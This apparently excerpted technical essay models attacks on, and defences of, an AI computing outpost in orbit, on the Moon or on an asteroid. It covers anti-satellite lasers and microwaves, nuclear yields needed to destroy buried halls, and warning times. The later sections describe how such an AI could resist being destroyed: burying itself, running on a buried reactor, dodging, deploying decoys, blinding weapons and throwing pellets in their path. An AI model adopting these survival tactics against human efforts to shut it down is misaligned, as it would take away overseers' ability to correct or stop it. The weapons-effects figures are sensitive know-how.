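| Dazzling a camera | 10 W | 600 joules | Part of the picture washes out, then recovers |
| Damaging a few pixels | 40 W | 2,400 joules | Permanent but small |
| Seriously damaging the sensor | Kilowatts | 60,000 joules or more | The camera fails but the satellite still works |
| Damaging the structure | 3 MW | 180 million joules | Fuel tanks may burst and panel supports weaken |

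An attacker can't be sure of dazzling a satellite's camera without damaging it, because the threshold for damage is almost impossible to predict. The foundation considers it harder to track the satellite accurately than to supply the laser's power.

An orbital data centre has to keep its solar panels facing the Sun, so losing the sensors that measure which way it is pointing could do more harm than losing a camera, which would matter little. A paper in *Space Solar Power Review* (vol. 7, nos. 3 & 4, 1988) notes that lasers can damage the filters and coatings on such sensors.

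Forden's 3 MW laser has a mirror 1 m wide and delivers about 1 MW per square metre to a satellite in LEO, ignoring losses in the air. Melting an aluminium sheet 2 mm thick takes about 5.7 million joules per square metre, so the laser would need about a minute if bare aluminium absorbs a tenth of the beam. A dark solar panel absorbs most of the light and would burn within seconds.

The same laser has much less effect on satellites in higher orbits. Forden calculates that it would heat the solar panels of a navigation satellite at 20,000 km from about 390 K to at most 450 K. Silicon panels would lose up to 25% of their efficiency and gallium arsenide panels about 10%, for the four hours or so that the satellite stayed in view. These figures assume the worst case, and the satellite's batteries might make up for the lost power.

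Lasers might help where there are too many satellites for missiles to destroy. At one minute per satellite, a single laser could attack at most 1,440 a day. The real number would be several times lower for data centres in dawn-dusk orbits, which pass over most ground sites only around sunrise and sunset, and clouds would reduce it further. Even so, a handful of lasers might keep pace with the roughly 365 satellites a day that SpaceX's Starmind network would add at its busiest. Nobody has publicly shown that a laser can destroy a satellite this way.

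### Damaging an outpost on the Moon

Radiators are vulnerable to lasers because they can shed at most 459 watts per square metre at 300 K. If a white coating absorbs 20% of the laser light, a beam of 2.3 kW per square metre adds as much heat as the radiator can shed. The outpost would then have to shut down its computers or let the radiator run at about 357 K (84 °C), which is too hot for most cooling systems.

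Solar panels can withstand more. If a dark panel in normal sunlight absorbs another ten times that intensity and loses heat from both faces, it settles at about 600 K. Ordinary solder melts at 456 K, so the table's threshold for ruining a panel is ten times sunlight, or 13.6 kW per square metre. Its threshold for structures is Forden's 1 MW per square metre.

| Mirror width | Power to overload a radiator | Power to ruin a solar panel | Power to damage a structure |
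|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.6 GW | 9.4 GW | 690 GW |
| 10 m | 16 MW | 94 MW | 6.9 GW |
| 30 m | 1.8 MW | 10 MW | 770 MW |
| 100 m | 0.16 MW | 0.94 MW | 69 MW |

The most powerful continuous-beam lasers have produced a few megawatts. Pulsed lasers reach far higher powers, but only for billionths of a second or less, which is too short to heat a distant solar panel much. MIRACL, an American chemical laser, can emit a multi-megawatt beam, and the Airborne Laser, which the US mounted in a Boeing 747 and cancelled in 2011, was in the megawatt class. The largest optical telescopes have mirrors about 10 m wide. With a mirror that size, a 2 MW laser at a wavelength of 1 micrometre would illuminate a target on the Moon with about a fifth of the intensity of sunlight, and it would need nearly 50 times more power to ruin a solar panel there. MIRACL's wavelength is about 3.8 micrometres, which would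 make the beam at the Moon another 14 times weaker.

A wider mirror would reduce the laser power needed. Europe's Extremely Large Telescope, under construction in Chile, will have a 39 m mirror. With perfect focus, a laser using a mirror that wide would need only about 6 MW to ruin a panel on the Moon. But telescope mirrors absorb several per cent of the light that hits them, which would be a serious problem at megawatt powers. An attacker could instead combine many small lasers into a wide array, as long as their waves stayed in step to within a fraction of a micrometre. Nobody has publicly done this at close to the necessary power and width.

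The outpost could also easily make the attacker's job harder. The Earth barely moves in the Moon's sky, so radiators could permanently face away from it. Solar panels have to follow the Sun, but would face the Earth squarely only around full Moon. A laser on the Earth can't reach the far side of the Moon.

For an asteroid 1 astronomical unit away, even a mirror 1 km across would need 1.4 GW to ruin a panel.

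### Air, aim and delay

All these figures assume perfect focus, which a laser on the ground can't achieve through turbulent air. Turbulence typically blurs a beam by about 5 microradians, or 5 mm for every kilometre it travels. At the Moon, that would widen the 94 m spot to nearly 2 km and cut its intensity about 400-fold.

Adaptive optics can recover much of the loss. A sensor measures how the air distorts light coming down from the target or an artificial star, and a flexible mirror changes shape hundreds of times a second to cancel the distortion. In 1990 the US launched a satellite, LACE, with three sets of sensors to measure how well such corrections worked on beams from the ground. But a powerful beam heats the air along its path, which spreads the light again, and thick cloud blocks the beam.

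Keeping the 10 m mirror's beam on one point on the Moon takes the same steadiness as keeping a pointer on a coin 100 km away. A wobble of 1 microradian would move the beam's spot 384 m, four times its width.

A laser must also aim ahead of a moving target. Light takes 3.3 milliseconds to travel to a satellite 500 km away and back, and the satellite moves 25 m in that time. Because the laser aims ahead, its beam passes through slightly different air from the air its sensor measured. A craft in low lunar orbit moves about 4 km during the 2.6-second round trip, but its path is predictable and it has little time to dodge.

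At 1 astronomical unit, light takes almost 17 minutes to make the round trip. In that time, a 1-tonne craft with a thrust of 1 newton, about the weight of an apple, could move 500 m. The beam from the kilometre-wide mirror would be about 360 m across, so the craft could move out of it. Machinery fixed to an asteroid couldn't escape this way.

### Moving the laser closer

A laser in space doesn't have to fire through the atmosphere and can get much closer to its target. From 100 km away, a 100 kW laser with a 1 m mirror would deliver about 2 MW per square metre, enough to damage a structure. In an orbit 100 km above the Moon, it could pass over both the near and far sides. On each pass directly over a site, it would be within 200 km for about three and a half minutes.

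A laser in space needs large radiators to shed its waste heat. If 40% of the electricity becomes light, a 100 kW laser also produces 150 kW of heat and needs about 330 square metres of radiating surface at 300 K to fire continuously. A 1 MW laser needs ten times that area. Short bursts would allow smaller radiators, because the craft could store heat and radiate it between shots. A chemical laser carries much of its heat away in its exhaust, but the Secure World Foundation notes that the exhaust could turn the satellite and spoil its aim.

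Sending such a laser to the Moon would take days, as it would for an impactor, and the craft would be much more complicated. But unlike an impactor, it could attack one site after another. The attacker would need to have built it in advance, and nobody has publicly tested one.

### The state of laser weapons

The best-known test against a real satellite was in October 1997, when the US fired the MIRACL laser at MSTI-3, an Air Force satellite that had finished its mission. The Pentagon said it wanted data for protecting American satellites, but it never published detailed results. Forden counts it as at least a test of aiming. The Secure World Foundation concludes that the US has the technology for a ground laser that could damage most types of satellite in LEO, but finds no public evidence that it has deployed one.

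China appears to be further along with ground lasers. In July 2026 the U.S. Space Force said the Chinese military had several that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors, and could have stronger ones that can damage structures by the mid-to-late 2020s.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) went further in late October, when its 130-page report *Challenges to Security in Space* said China might field directed-energy weapons, which include both lasers and microwaves, in orbit by the late 2020s. This is according to Deng (2026) in *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats while accelerating its own military*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays SpaceNews's account. Altman (2026), in *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites*, also reports the warning and puts the date at the end of the decade.

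This is a forecast, and the DIA's earlier forecast for ground lasers is a reason for caution. DefenseScoop reported that the agency's 2022 edition already expected more powerful Chinese systems by the mid-to-late 2020s. Four years later, the Space Force still describes lasers that damage structures as something China "could" have by then. A Chinese military commentator quoted by Deng says Washington is exaggerating the threat to justify its own weapons. The US does have a motive, since it announced in September that it had weapons in orbit, but that doesn't make the assessment wrong. There is no public evidence of a Chinese test in orbit, and there are no public figures for power and mirror size, which outsiders would need to estimate the range.

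### Microwaves

Microwaves follow the same formula, but their wavelengths are tens of thousands of times longer, so their beams spread much faster. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a dish 100 m across makes a spot 366 m wide at 500 km and 281 km wide at the Moon. The dish would have to be 300 km across to focus as tightly as the 10 m laser mirror.

A microwave weapon usually works by sending short, intense pulses that create unwanted voltages in wires and circuits, rather than by heating. As a rough guide, unshielded electronics malfunction in fields of several hundred to a few thousand volts per metre, and permanent damage usually takes 10,000 or more. A 1 GW pulse from the 100 m dish would produce about 1,900 volts per metre at 500 km, which might crash a satellite's computers but probably wouldn't destroy them. Reaching 10,000 volts per metre would take about 28 GW. At that power, a pulse lasting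 a ten-millionth of a second contains only 2,800 joules, so the hard part is generating the peak power rather than supplying the energy.

At the Moon, the 1 GW pulse would produce about 2.5 volts per metre, less than ordinary household electronics have to tolerate.

A microwave beam's wide spot makes it easier to aim at satellites in a large LEO constellation, and the beam passes through cloud. Ron Lerch of the Space Force said that China's new five-year plan includes ground-based microwave weapons for use against such constellations, according to Defense Daily's *Directed Energy Systems, Stealth Satellites Areas Of Concern In Chinese Roadmap*. Chinese papers discuss them as a cheaper alternative to missiles. This is good evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that China has a working weapon. Metal enclosures and cable filters can block much of the pulse.

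### A laser at the outpost

An outpost with plenty of solar power could also fire lasers at spacecraft near the Earth. *State of the Art and Evolution of High Energy Laser Weapons*, a DIA reference paper, notes that no air weakens or spreads a beam in space, so the size of the focusing telescope limits the range. An outpost on the Moon would have this advantage because the Moon has almost no air. It could also use lasers to dazzle the sensors of incoming weapons.

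To ruin solar panels on satellites near the Earth, a lunar outpost would need the same 94 MW laser and 10 m mirror that an attacker on the Earth would need against the Moon. At 40% efficiency, the laser would use 235 MW of electricity, which a square of solar panels about 760 m on each side could supply in full sunlight. The outpost would also have to shed 141 MW of heat. An outpost of that size would be a substantial industrial site, but it could threaten communications, navigation and tracking satellites without launching anything.

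The much larger laser in the forum post described at the start, with a beam wider than the Earth, is a far more distant prospect. Even doubling the sunlight on the Earth's day side with such a beam would take about a billion square kilometres of solar panels, twice the surface area of the planet.

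## Protection by burial

Soil and rock stop lasers, microwaves and X-rays, so an AI that expected an attack would probably put its computers underground. Fifty metres of lunar rock would also protect them from the impact of any spacecraft, but not from a large nuclear weapon exploding on the ground above. A buried outpost still has to collect power and get rid of heat, and the equipment for both normally sits on the surface, where it is easy to wreck.

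### A few metres of soil

The Moon's loose surface layer, called regolith, averages about 5 m deep in the dark lava plains and 12 m in the highlands, according to *Probing the Moon from Future Asteroid Impacts* (2025). Missions have sampled it only down to 3 m, as Mittelholz, Stähler and colleagues (2026) note in *Lava Tube Exploration with LunarLeaper*.

A thin cover of soil stops most radiation from the Sun. Matthiä and Berger (2024), in *Radiation Exposure and Shielding Effects on the Lunar Surface*, calculated that a few centimetres would keep an astronaut's dose from historical solar storms within NASA's limits. Cosmic rays are harder to block because they break up atoms in the soil and create new particles. The equivalent of a little over 1 m of loose soil cut the yearly dose, weighted for harm to people, by only about 25%.

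Computers tolerate far more radiation than people. Absorbing roughly 0.1 joules per kilogram a year, they would take 4,000 years to reach the dose at which Petersen and colleagues assumed satellites fail. Single particles could still corrupt data, but about 6 m of soil would put as much mass overhead as Earth's atmosphere does.

Small meteoroids are a minor threat too. *Micrometeoroid Impact Rate Analysis for an Artemis-Era Lunar Base* (2025) estimates that one would penetrate a shielded base the size of the International Space Station every 27 to 42 years. For a 1 kg stone falling vertically at 20 km/s, the earlier rule for loose ground and a formula for lunar soil in *Analysis of Moon impact flashes detected during the 2012 and 2013 Perseids* (2015) both give a crater about 6 m wide. Small lunar craters are a tenth to a fifth as deep as they are wide, so this one would be at most about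 1.2 m deep.

Three metres of soil would protect a site from almost everything except a weapon. A 600 kg craft arriving at 2.5 km/s, the slowest speed for a direct flight from Earth, would dig 2 to 4 m into the soil.

Burying an outpost on the Moon would take a modest amount of digging. Covering a hall 20 m square and 5 m high with 3 m of soil, including sloping banks at the sides, would take about 6,000 cubic metres of soil, or 9,500 tonnes. A machine that moved 10 tonnes an hour would need 40 days of continuous work. The soil would put a pressure of about 8 kilopascals on the roof, the same as 80 cm of water on Earth.

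### Lava tubes

A lava tube forms when the surface of a lava flow hardens and the liquid underneath drains away. An AI that found one would get a thick roof without digging. Images from orbit show about 300 pits on the Moon where the ground has fallen in, but Mittelholz and colleagues count only 16 in the lava plains, where a pit is most likely to lead to a large tube.

The best evidence for a cave comes from one of those 16, in Mare Tranquillitatis. *Radar evidence of an accessible cave conduit on the Moon* (2024) reanalysed radar images that NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter took in 2010, and attributed part of the echo to a passage leading off the floor of the pit. The team had first tested the method on previously surveyed caves in Spain and Yemen. According to Eos' *Lunar lava tube revealed beneath collapsed pit*, the pit is about 100 m across and 105 m deep, and the passage is at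 least 45 m wide, 30 to 80 m long and reaches 135 to 175 m below the surface. Robert Wagner, a planetary scientist who was not involved in the study, cautioned that the passage might not connect to a larger cave.

Gravity measurements suggest much bigger spaces. In November 2026 Juan Losarcos and Andrew Dombard reported four places where the Moon's gravity is unusually weak, which could mean tubes 1 to 2 km wide under about 100 m of rock (Anderson, 2026, *Huge lava tubes on the moon detected in gravity data*). Losarcos called the tubes "a possibility, but not a certainty" (Greenwood, 2026, *Scientists find evidence of 4 huge hidden tunnels on the moon*). Caution is sensible because some earlier estimates from gravity data implied tubes 9 km wide, too wide for their roofs to stay up (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Find New Evidence of Enormous Tunnels Under Surface of Moon*). NASA plans a mission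 called GIMLI to look for a tube from the ground at the Marius Hills Pit (Anderson, 2026, *Caves on the moon are target of new NASA mission*).

Models differ on how thick a lava tube's roof must be. Blair, Chappaz and Sood (2017), in *The structural stability of lunar lava tubes*, found that a tube 1 km wide could stand with a roof only 2 m thick, and that one 5 km wide might stand if it were 500 m down. Theinat, Modiriasari and Bobet (2020), in *Lunar lava tubes*, agree that tubes 1 km wide can stand, but find that wider ones may need a few hundred metres of rock. Both results depend on the strength of lunar rock, and Mittelholz and colleagues point out that there are few observations of how fractured it is. The models deal with a roof's own weight rather than the shock of an explosion, so a roof that has stood for 3 billion years could still fall if a bomb went off above it.

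An outpost in a lunar lava tube would be hard to keep secret. *Current Evidence of Lunar Lava Tubes and Associated Surface Features* (Losarcos and Dombard, 2026) includes a map of candidate tubes and known pits, so an attacker would know which places to watch. The Tranquillitatis pit is also wide enough for a steeply falling weapon to enter.

### How deep weapons reach

A spacecraft that relies on collision makes only a shallow crater. At 6 km/s, a 600 kg craft makes a crater 2.5 to 5 m deep in soil and about 1 m deep in solid rock. The empty Saturn rocket stages that hit the Moon during the Apollo programme weighed about 14 tonnes and, according to NASA, left craters more than 35 m across, which suggests a depth of several metres. Hollow craft make smaller craters than compact ones, so *Assessment of the 5 August 2026 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Lunar Impact* (2026) treated the standard crater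 formula as an upper limit.

A long, dense rod does better. At several kilometres a second, metal and rock both flow like liquids, and the rod digs to a depth of roughly:

L × √(ρ_rod / ρ_rock)

A 600 kg tungsten rod 3 m long would reach about 8 m into rock, and reaching 50 m would take a rod 20 m long.

A penetrator is a hard, narrow casing that survives impact and carries a warhead underground. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a study for the US government, gives calculated penetration depths of 12 m in medium-strength rock and 30 m in weak rock. Penetrators on Earth hit the ground at around 1 km/s or less and tend to break up at much higher speeds. One aimed at the Moon would have to brake from 2.5 km/s to about 1 km/s, which would use about 38% of its mass as propellant.

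Nuclear explosions reach deeper because the shock keeps moving through the ground after the crater stops growing. When the shock reaches a tunnel, it reflects off the empty space and pulls on the rock. Rock is much weaker under tension than under compression, so slabs break off the ceiling. *Shock Effects of Surface and Subsurface Bursts* describes the same process, called spalling, at the ground surface.

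A weapon that explodes a few metres underground puts far more of its energy into this shock than one that explodes on the surface. The National Research Council estimates that such a weapon needs 15 to 25 times less explosive power to do the same damage, and that a depth of 3 m gives most of the benefit.

| Threat | Depth it reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 kg meteoroid at 20 km/s | About 1 m of soil |
| 600 kg craft at 6 km/s | 2.5 to 5 m of soil, or 1 m of rock |
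| 600 kg tungsten rod | 8 m of rock |
| Penetrator, before its warhead explodes | 12 to 30 m of rock |
| One-megaton burst on the surface | 80 to 125 m |
| 300-kiloton burst 3 m down | 150 to 200 m |
| One-megaton burst 3 m down | 220 to 300 m |

The nuclear figures are the depths at which a weapon would very probably do severe damage to a strongly built tunnel. They come from the National Research Council's estimates for the Earth, and the lower end of each range is for sound granite. The evidence is thin because the US had exposed tunnels to damaging shock in only eight underground nuclear tests, and only two of them were dedicated to structures in granite. On the Moon, the loose surface soil would absorb some of the shock.

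### A site under 50 m of lunar rock

Suppose the AI digs the same 20 m hall under 50 m of rock and reaches it by a tunnel 4 m wide and 4 m high that drops 1 m for every 7 m of length. It must remove about 7,700 cubic metres of rock, or 23,000 tonnes. At 30 kWh per cubic metre, roughly what tunnelling machines use in hard rock on Earth, the digging would take 1 MW for ten days. Keeping the machines working in abrasive dust would probably be harder than supplying the energy. The rock above the hall would exert a pressure of about 0.24 megapascals, a tiny fraction of what solid basalt can bear.

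No spacecraft in the table could reach the hall by crashing into the ground above it. Even a refuelled Starship, 250 tonnes with its cargo, hitting loose soil at 2.5 km/s would make a crater only 10 to 20 m deep.

The nuclear yield needed follows from a standard rule that the depth of damage grows with the cube root of the yield. The National Research Council's own figures fit it, since going from 300 kilotons to one megaton increases the depth from 200 to 300 m. If a yield Y₀ reaches a depth d₀, the yield needed for 50 m is:

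Y = Y₀ × (50/d₀)³

If a one-megaton surface explosion reaches 125 m and the required yield grows with the cube of depth, reaching an outpost 50 m down would take 64 kilotons. The granite estimate of 6 megatons for 150 m gives about 220 kilotons for the same outpost. If the weapon explodes 3 m below the surface, the same calculation gives 5 to 11 kilotons. Many existing warheads are powerful enough, but none is built to fly to the Moon.

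The harder problem is knowing where to aim. A one-megaton surface burst would have to go off within about 65 to 115 m of the point directly above the hall. Observers might see the entrance and the heap of excavated rock, but the tunnel could lead 350 m away in any direction. Covering that circle would take roughly 11 to 34 one-megaton weapons. Gravity measurements from orbit average over tens of kilometres, so they couldn't narrow the search. Radar or gravity instruments on the surface could, but the AI might stop them from landing.

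Digging deeper would also defeat the weapons. By the same rule, destroying a target 500 m down would take 64 to 220 megatons for a surface burst, more than the largest bomb ever tested, or 5 to 11 megatons for a bomb that explodes 3 m down. The National Research Council reports that a few military sites on Earth are already 500 to 700 m deep.

### Inside an asteroid

An asteroid 500 m across has so little gravity that the pressure at its centre is about 50 pascals, the same as under 5 mm of water on Earth. A tunnel needs almost no roof strength, but a digging machine must be anchored or it will push itself off the surface. An outpost could be buried no more than 250 m deep in such an asteroid, or about 75 m deep in Dimorphos.

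In a solid asteroid, a shock travels easily and reflects off every surface. The simulated one-megaton burst described earlier damaged more than nine-tenths of a 160 m asteroid, so a computer at the centre of one that size would be in serious danger. The centre of a 500 m asteroid is deeper than the shock from a one-megaton surface burst would reach on Earth, and about as deep as the shock from a buried burst would reach. Those depths on Earth assume ground that extends indefinitely, so reflections could make the damage inside a small asteroid worse.

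Most asteroids larger than about 200 m seem to be piles of rubble. The gaps between the pieces would help protect a buried room from shock, but the pile is only weakly held together. Pulling every piece of a 500 m asteroid away from the rest takes about 4 billion joules, roughly the energy in a tonne of TNT.

A 600 kg spacecraft at 6 km/s carries nearly three times that much but wouldn't scatter the asteroid, because almost all of its energy goes into crushing and heating rock near the impact. In computer models, a collision typically has to deliver around 200 joules per kilogram to do that, or 7.5 kilotons for the whole asteroid, which would take a 1,750-tonne spacecraft at the same speed. If a one-megaton bomb put a twentieth of its energy into the rubble, it would deliver almost seven times that threshold. The true threshold could be several times higher or lower, but a bomb of that size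 would probably scatter the asteroid.

If an attack scattered an asteroid, a strongly built module inside it might drift off intact among the boulders, though cut off from its power and cooling. The attacker would then have many small, moving pieces to check.

### What has to stay on the surface

Solar panels need sunlight and antennas need a clear view of the sky, so both would have to stay on the surface above a buried outpost, along with the landing site for cargo craft and the tunnel entrance. An attacker could collapse the entrance, but digging machines inside might clear 10 m of fallen rock within days.

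If a site can't release its heat underground, its radiators are its largest exposed part. The first column of areas is for a perfect radiator at 300 K with nothing warm in view. The last column is for a white panel that lies flat near the Moon's equator at noon and absorbs a fifth of the sunlight hitting it.

| Heat to shed | Radiating surface | Square panel that radiates from both sides | Flat panel at noon |
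|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 2,200 m² | 33 m on each side | 5,300 m² |
| 100 MW | 220,000 m² | 330 m on each side | 530,000 m² |

Standing the panel upright near the equator doesn't solve the problem, because the ground there gets hotter than 120 °C at midday and heats the panel. Sites near the poles are cooler.

These areas make easy targets. If the 600 kg craft deliberately broke up into 600,000 one-gram pellets spread over a circle 200 m across, about 19 would hit every square metre at 2.5 km/s, each with roughly the energy of a rifle bullet. Few cooling pipes or solar panels would still work. The radiators of a 100 MW site cover a larger area, but the same pellets spread across it could still make nearly three holes in every square metre. Nobody has publicly tested such a weapon, though it needs no better aim than DART had.

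### How long a buried computer would run

Without radiators, a computer can run only until its surroundings get too hot. Ten tonnes of computer racks producing 1 MW of heat would warm by 30 K in about three minutes. A tank holding 100 tonnes of water would add three and a half hours.

Solid rock can take up more heat, but slowly. If q watts flow into each square metre of wall, the wall's surface warms after a time t by:

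ΔT = (2q/k) × √(αt/π)

Here k is the rock's thermal conductivity, about 2 watts per metre per kelvin, and α, which measures how fast heat spreads through it, is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ m²/s. The 20 m hall has 1,200 square metres of floor, walls and ceiling, so 1 MW of heat would warm them by 80 K in about ten hours. Loose soil and rubble would carry the heat away much more slowly, because in a vacuum they insulate better than most foams.

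The AI could prepare for this by drilling boreholes into the rock and fitting them with pipes. Storing a year's heat from a 1 MW site would mean warming about 260,000 cubic metres of rock, a cube 64 m on each side, by 50 K. This would take roughly 10 km of boreholes spaced 5 m apart. A 100 MW site would need 1,000 km.

A large lava tube would make this much easier. A stretch 1 km long and 1 km wide has over 2 million square metres of rock surface, and radiators inside could radiate their heat onto it. An outpost releasing 1 MW of heat would warm the walls by only 1.3 K in a year, but one releasing 100 MW would warm them by 50 K in less than two months, so a large industrial site would still need radiators outside. If tubes this wide exist, a small outpost in one could do without surface radiators for many years.

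A buried outpost would still need power. A solar-powered site away from the poles has to store enough energy for a two-week night, which takes about 1,400 tonnes of present-day batteries per megawatt. It could run on those batteries after losing its panels, but a buried reactor would last far longer. Generating 1 MW of electricity for a year at 30% efficiency would use only about 1.3 kg of uranium-235. The reactor would bring the total heat to 3.3 MW, but that would warm the walls of the kilometre-wide tube by only 14 K in ten years. Nobody has yet run a reactor on the Moon, and the first ones would have to come from Earth with their fuel.

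### Disabled or destroyed

An outpost buried as deep as an AI could quickly reach could still be destroyed. A few metres of soil won't stop a direct hit by a spacecraft, and a nuclear weapon of moderate size could destroy a hall under 50 m of rock if the attacker knew the hall's location. A tube under 100 m of rock is near the limit of what a one-megaton surface burst could destroy on Earth, but its wide roof might collapse more easily than a narrow tunnel's.

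Burial makes an outpost much harder to disable permanently. An AI that lost its radiators could cut its computers to 1% of their power, and the 100 tonnes of water would then last two weeks instead of three and a half hours. It could also switch the computers off entirely, because stored data needs no power, and leave a few battery-powered robots to bring out spare panels and radiators. At 5 kg per square metre, the spares for a 1 MW site might weigh about 18 tonnes.

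An attacker could keep wrecking these replacements with 600 kg craft, each much lighter than the equipment it destroyed. That would hold back a solar-powered outpost for as long as the strikes continued and the AI couldn't stop them. But a reactor 500 m down, with enough rock to absorb its heat, would keep running. Strikes on the surface could still cut the AI's communications and stop it from shipping equipment elsewhere, though it could use the reactor's power to dig new entrances and build more machines underground.

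## Warning time and defence against incoming strikes

Repeated strikes on an outpost's panels and radiators would work only while the AI couldn't stop the incoming weapons. In low Earth orbit it would have about six minutes to react to a missile, and in the main asteroid belt at least seven months. The extra time would help mobile spacecraft more than a base built into the Moon or an asteroid.

### How much warning an outpost gets

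The figures in the table are for an AI that notices the launch, or the burn that sends a weapon out of Earth orbit, as soon as it happens. The last column shows how far a free-flying craft would end up from its predicted position if it changed its speed by 1 m/s at that moment.

| Outpost | Time until impact | Shift from a 1 m/s burn |
|---|---|---|
| LEO, 550 km up | About 6 minutes | 350 m |
| GEO | About 4 hours | 15 km |
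| Near the Moon | 2 to 5 days | 180 km or more |
| Asteroid on an Earth-like orbit | Up to 18 months | Up to 140,000 km |
| Middle of the main belt | 7.5 to 15 months | 19,000 to 60,000 km |

Some weapons give much less warning. A co-orbital weapon already within a few kilometres of its target could strike within seconds. A laser gives no warning, because the beam arrives at the same time as the light that would reveal it.

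### What gives an attack away

A rocket's exhaust is very bright in the infrared. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American early-warning satellites have watched for missile launches from GEO since the 1970s. The same flame looks about 115 times fainter from the Moon than from GEO, so a telescope there would need a mirror about 11 times as wide to collect as much light. An outpost in the asteroid belt would have to pick out the flame beside Earth's glare, but the AI could place small lookout satellites closer to Earth. Their signals would take at most about half an hour to reach the outpost.

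The Aerospace Corporation's *Kinetic Physical Attack* notes that direct-ascent attacks are easy to attribute because their launches are easy to detect. But most rockets carry ordinary cargo, and the AI might not know that one was a weapon until its last burn put it on a collision course. An attacker could also destroy the AI's warning sensors first. The Secure World Foundation cites an analysis by Wang Ting that found American early-warning satellites over Asia were the most likely target for the kind of weapon China may have tested in 2013.

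A weapon still reflects sunlight and gives off heat after its engine stops. The 40 cm telescope that Thornton and colleagues simulated could detect a one-square-metre object at 400,000 km with a 30-second exposure. A weapon approaching at 5 km/s covers that distance in 22 hours. In the middle of the main belt, where sunlight is a seventh as strong as near Earth, the same telescope would detect it at about 150,000 km, or eight hours away. An infrared telescope as sensitive as NEO Surveyor could detect a room-temperature craft giving off 1 kW of heat 34 to 54 hours before impact.

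Finding the weapon would be harder than those figures suggest. Astronomers usually spot asteroids and spacecraft by their movement against the stars, but an object on a collision course stays at almost the same point in the sky and gets brighter. On the 7.5-month path to the middle of the belt, a weapon would also arrive from about 17 degrees from the Sun, inside the 20-degree zone that Thornton and colleagues assumed their telescope couldn't observe. Its sunlit side would face away from the outpost. A second telescope a few million kilometres to one side would have a much better view.

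### Moving out of the way

A small burn made early enough can move a satellite a long way. If a satellite at 550 km speeds up by 1 m/s, each orbit takes 2.3 seconds longer. After a day, or 15 orbits, it reaches the planned collision point 34 seconds late, which corresponds to the 260 km drift calculated earlier. For a 1-tonne satellite, the burn uses about 300 g of propellant.

In practice, the attacker's radars would measure the new orbit well within that day, so the satellite gains most by moving after the missile launches. The same burn would then shift it only about 350 m, and a kill vehicle that detects the change with a minute to go needs about 6 m/s of sideways speed to correct for it. Many satellites can't move even that far in time because their electric thrusters are too weak. A thrust of 0.1 newtons would move a 1-tonne satellite 6 m in six minutes, which might not carry it clear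 of the impact.

Farther out, a dodge works if the weapon sees it late. If a station changes its speed by δv at a time T before impact, and the weapon corrects its course at a time t before impact, the weapon needs a speed change of:

δv × T / t

If a station in deep space makes a 1 m/s burn a day before a weapon is due to hit, it will be 86 km from its predicted position by the time of impact. To follow it, the weapon must change its velocity by 1 m/s if it responds immediately, 24 m/s if it responds an hour before impact, and 144 m/s if it responds ten minutes before.

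A weapon with a good camera would probably respond early to a station's attempt to dodge. At 400,000 km, a camera as sharp as DART's could measure the station's shift within an hour or two, if the station was bright enough to see. The station would then have to keep manoeuvring. Each 1 m/s change in velocity takes about 320 kg of propellant for a 1,000-tonne station, but about 200 g for a 600 kg weapon. Small free-flying modules would therefore do much better than one large station.

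A base on an asteroid can't dodge an incoming weapon. A rocky asteroid 500 m across weighs roughly 160 million tonnes. Moving it 250 m in a day, just enough for a weapon aimed at its centre to miss, would take about 150 tonnes of propellant. The weapon could correct its course ten minutes before impact with about 80 g of propellant. A lunar base can't dodge either, because the Moon is nearly 500 billion times heavier than the asteroid.

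Equipment on the surface can still move. A vehicle travelling at 1 km/h could carry computers 50 km across the Moon during the fastest flight from Earth. Robots could also fold up solar panels and radiators and keep them underground until the strike was over, if the computers could run on stored power or shut down.

### Decoys, blinding and spreading out

In a vacuum, a balloon coasts along the same path as a heavy machine, so a weapon's sensors can't distinguish them by their motion. A balloon 10 m across made of thin plastic film weighs about 5 kg. If it is painted black and floats in sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun, it settles at about 5 °C and gives off 107 kW of heat, similar to a small computing site. In low Earth orbit, drag from the thin air would expose the balloon by making it sink about 36 km a day at an altitude of 550 km, but a missile would arrive within six minutes,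 before the balloon had sunk more than about 150 m.

The AI could also blind the weapon's camera, which has to point straight at the outpost. A camera like DART's would first see a 20 m installation as a single pixel from 4,100 km away. At that distance, a 1 kW laser with a 10 cm mirror, shining at the camera from a 500 m asteroid, would look more than 100,000 times as bright as the whole asteroid. If the weapon never saw the installation again, an error of 10 cm/s in its sideways speed would make it miss its aim point by nearly 70 m. The attacker could fit filters to the camera. It could also program the weapon to steer towards the laser, so the AI would put the laser well away from anything valuable.

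Spacing modules a few hundred metres apart protects against collisions with few drawbacks, since a single hit would rarely damage more than one. Protecting them against nuclear weapons requires much wider spacing, because X-rays from a one-megaton burst can damage solar panels up to about 760 km away. At that separation, signals between modules take 2.5 milliseconds each way, which would slow any computation that needs them to exchange data constantly.

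### How little it takes to wreck a weapon

A fast weapon is easy to damage because its own speed supplies the energy of any collision. At 5 km/s, each kilogram of material in its path hits with 12.5 megajoules. Lewis and Kessler's rule is that a collision shatters a craft if it delivers 40 joules per gram of the craft's mass, so a 2 kg lump would shatter a 600 kg craft. A one-gram pellet hits with about four times the energy of a rifle bullet and could smash the craft's camera or puncture a fuel tank.

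The AI could put pellets in an incoming weapon's way without tracking it precisely, because the weapon has to end its flight at the outpost. One-gram pellets spread across a circle 200 m wide, one per square metre, would total only 31 kg. A craft with a front of two square metres would hit two on average and have an 86% chance of hitting at least one. Near a small asteroid, the pellets could drift in place for hours. On the Moon, pellets thrown 3 km up would fall back within about two minutes, so the AI would have to time the launch to the weapon's arrival.

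But a wrecked weapon keeps moving towards its target. Say the pieces fly apart sideways at up to 50 m/s:

| Distance from the outpost at break-up | Width of the circle the pieces hit | Mass that hits a 20 m square installation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 200 m | About 8 kg |
| 1,000 km | 20 km | Less than 1 g |

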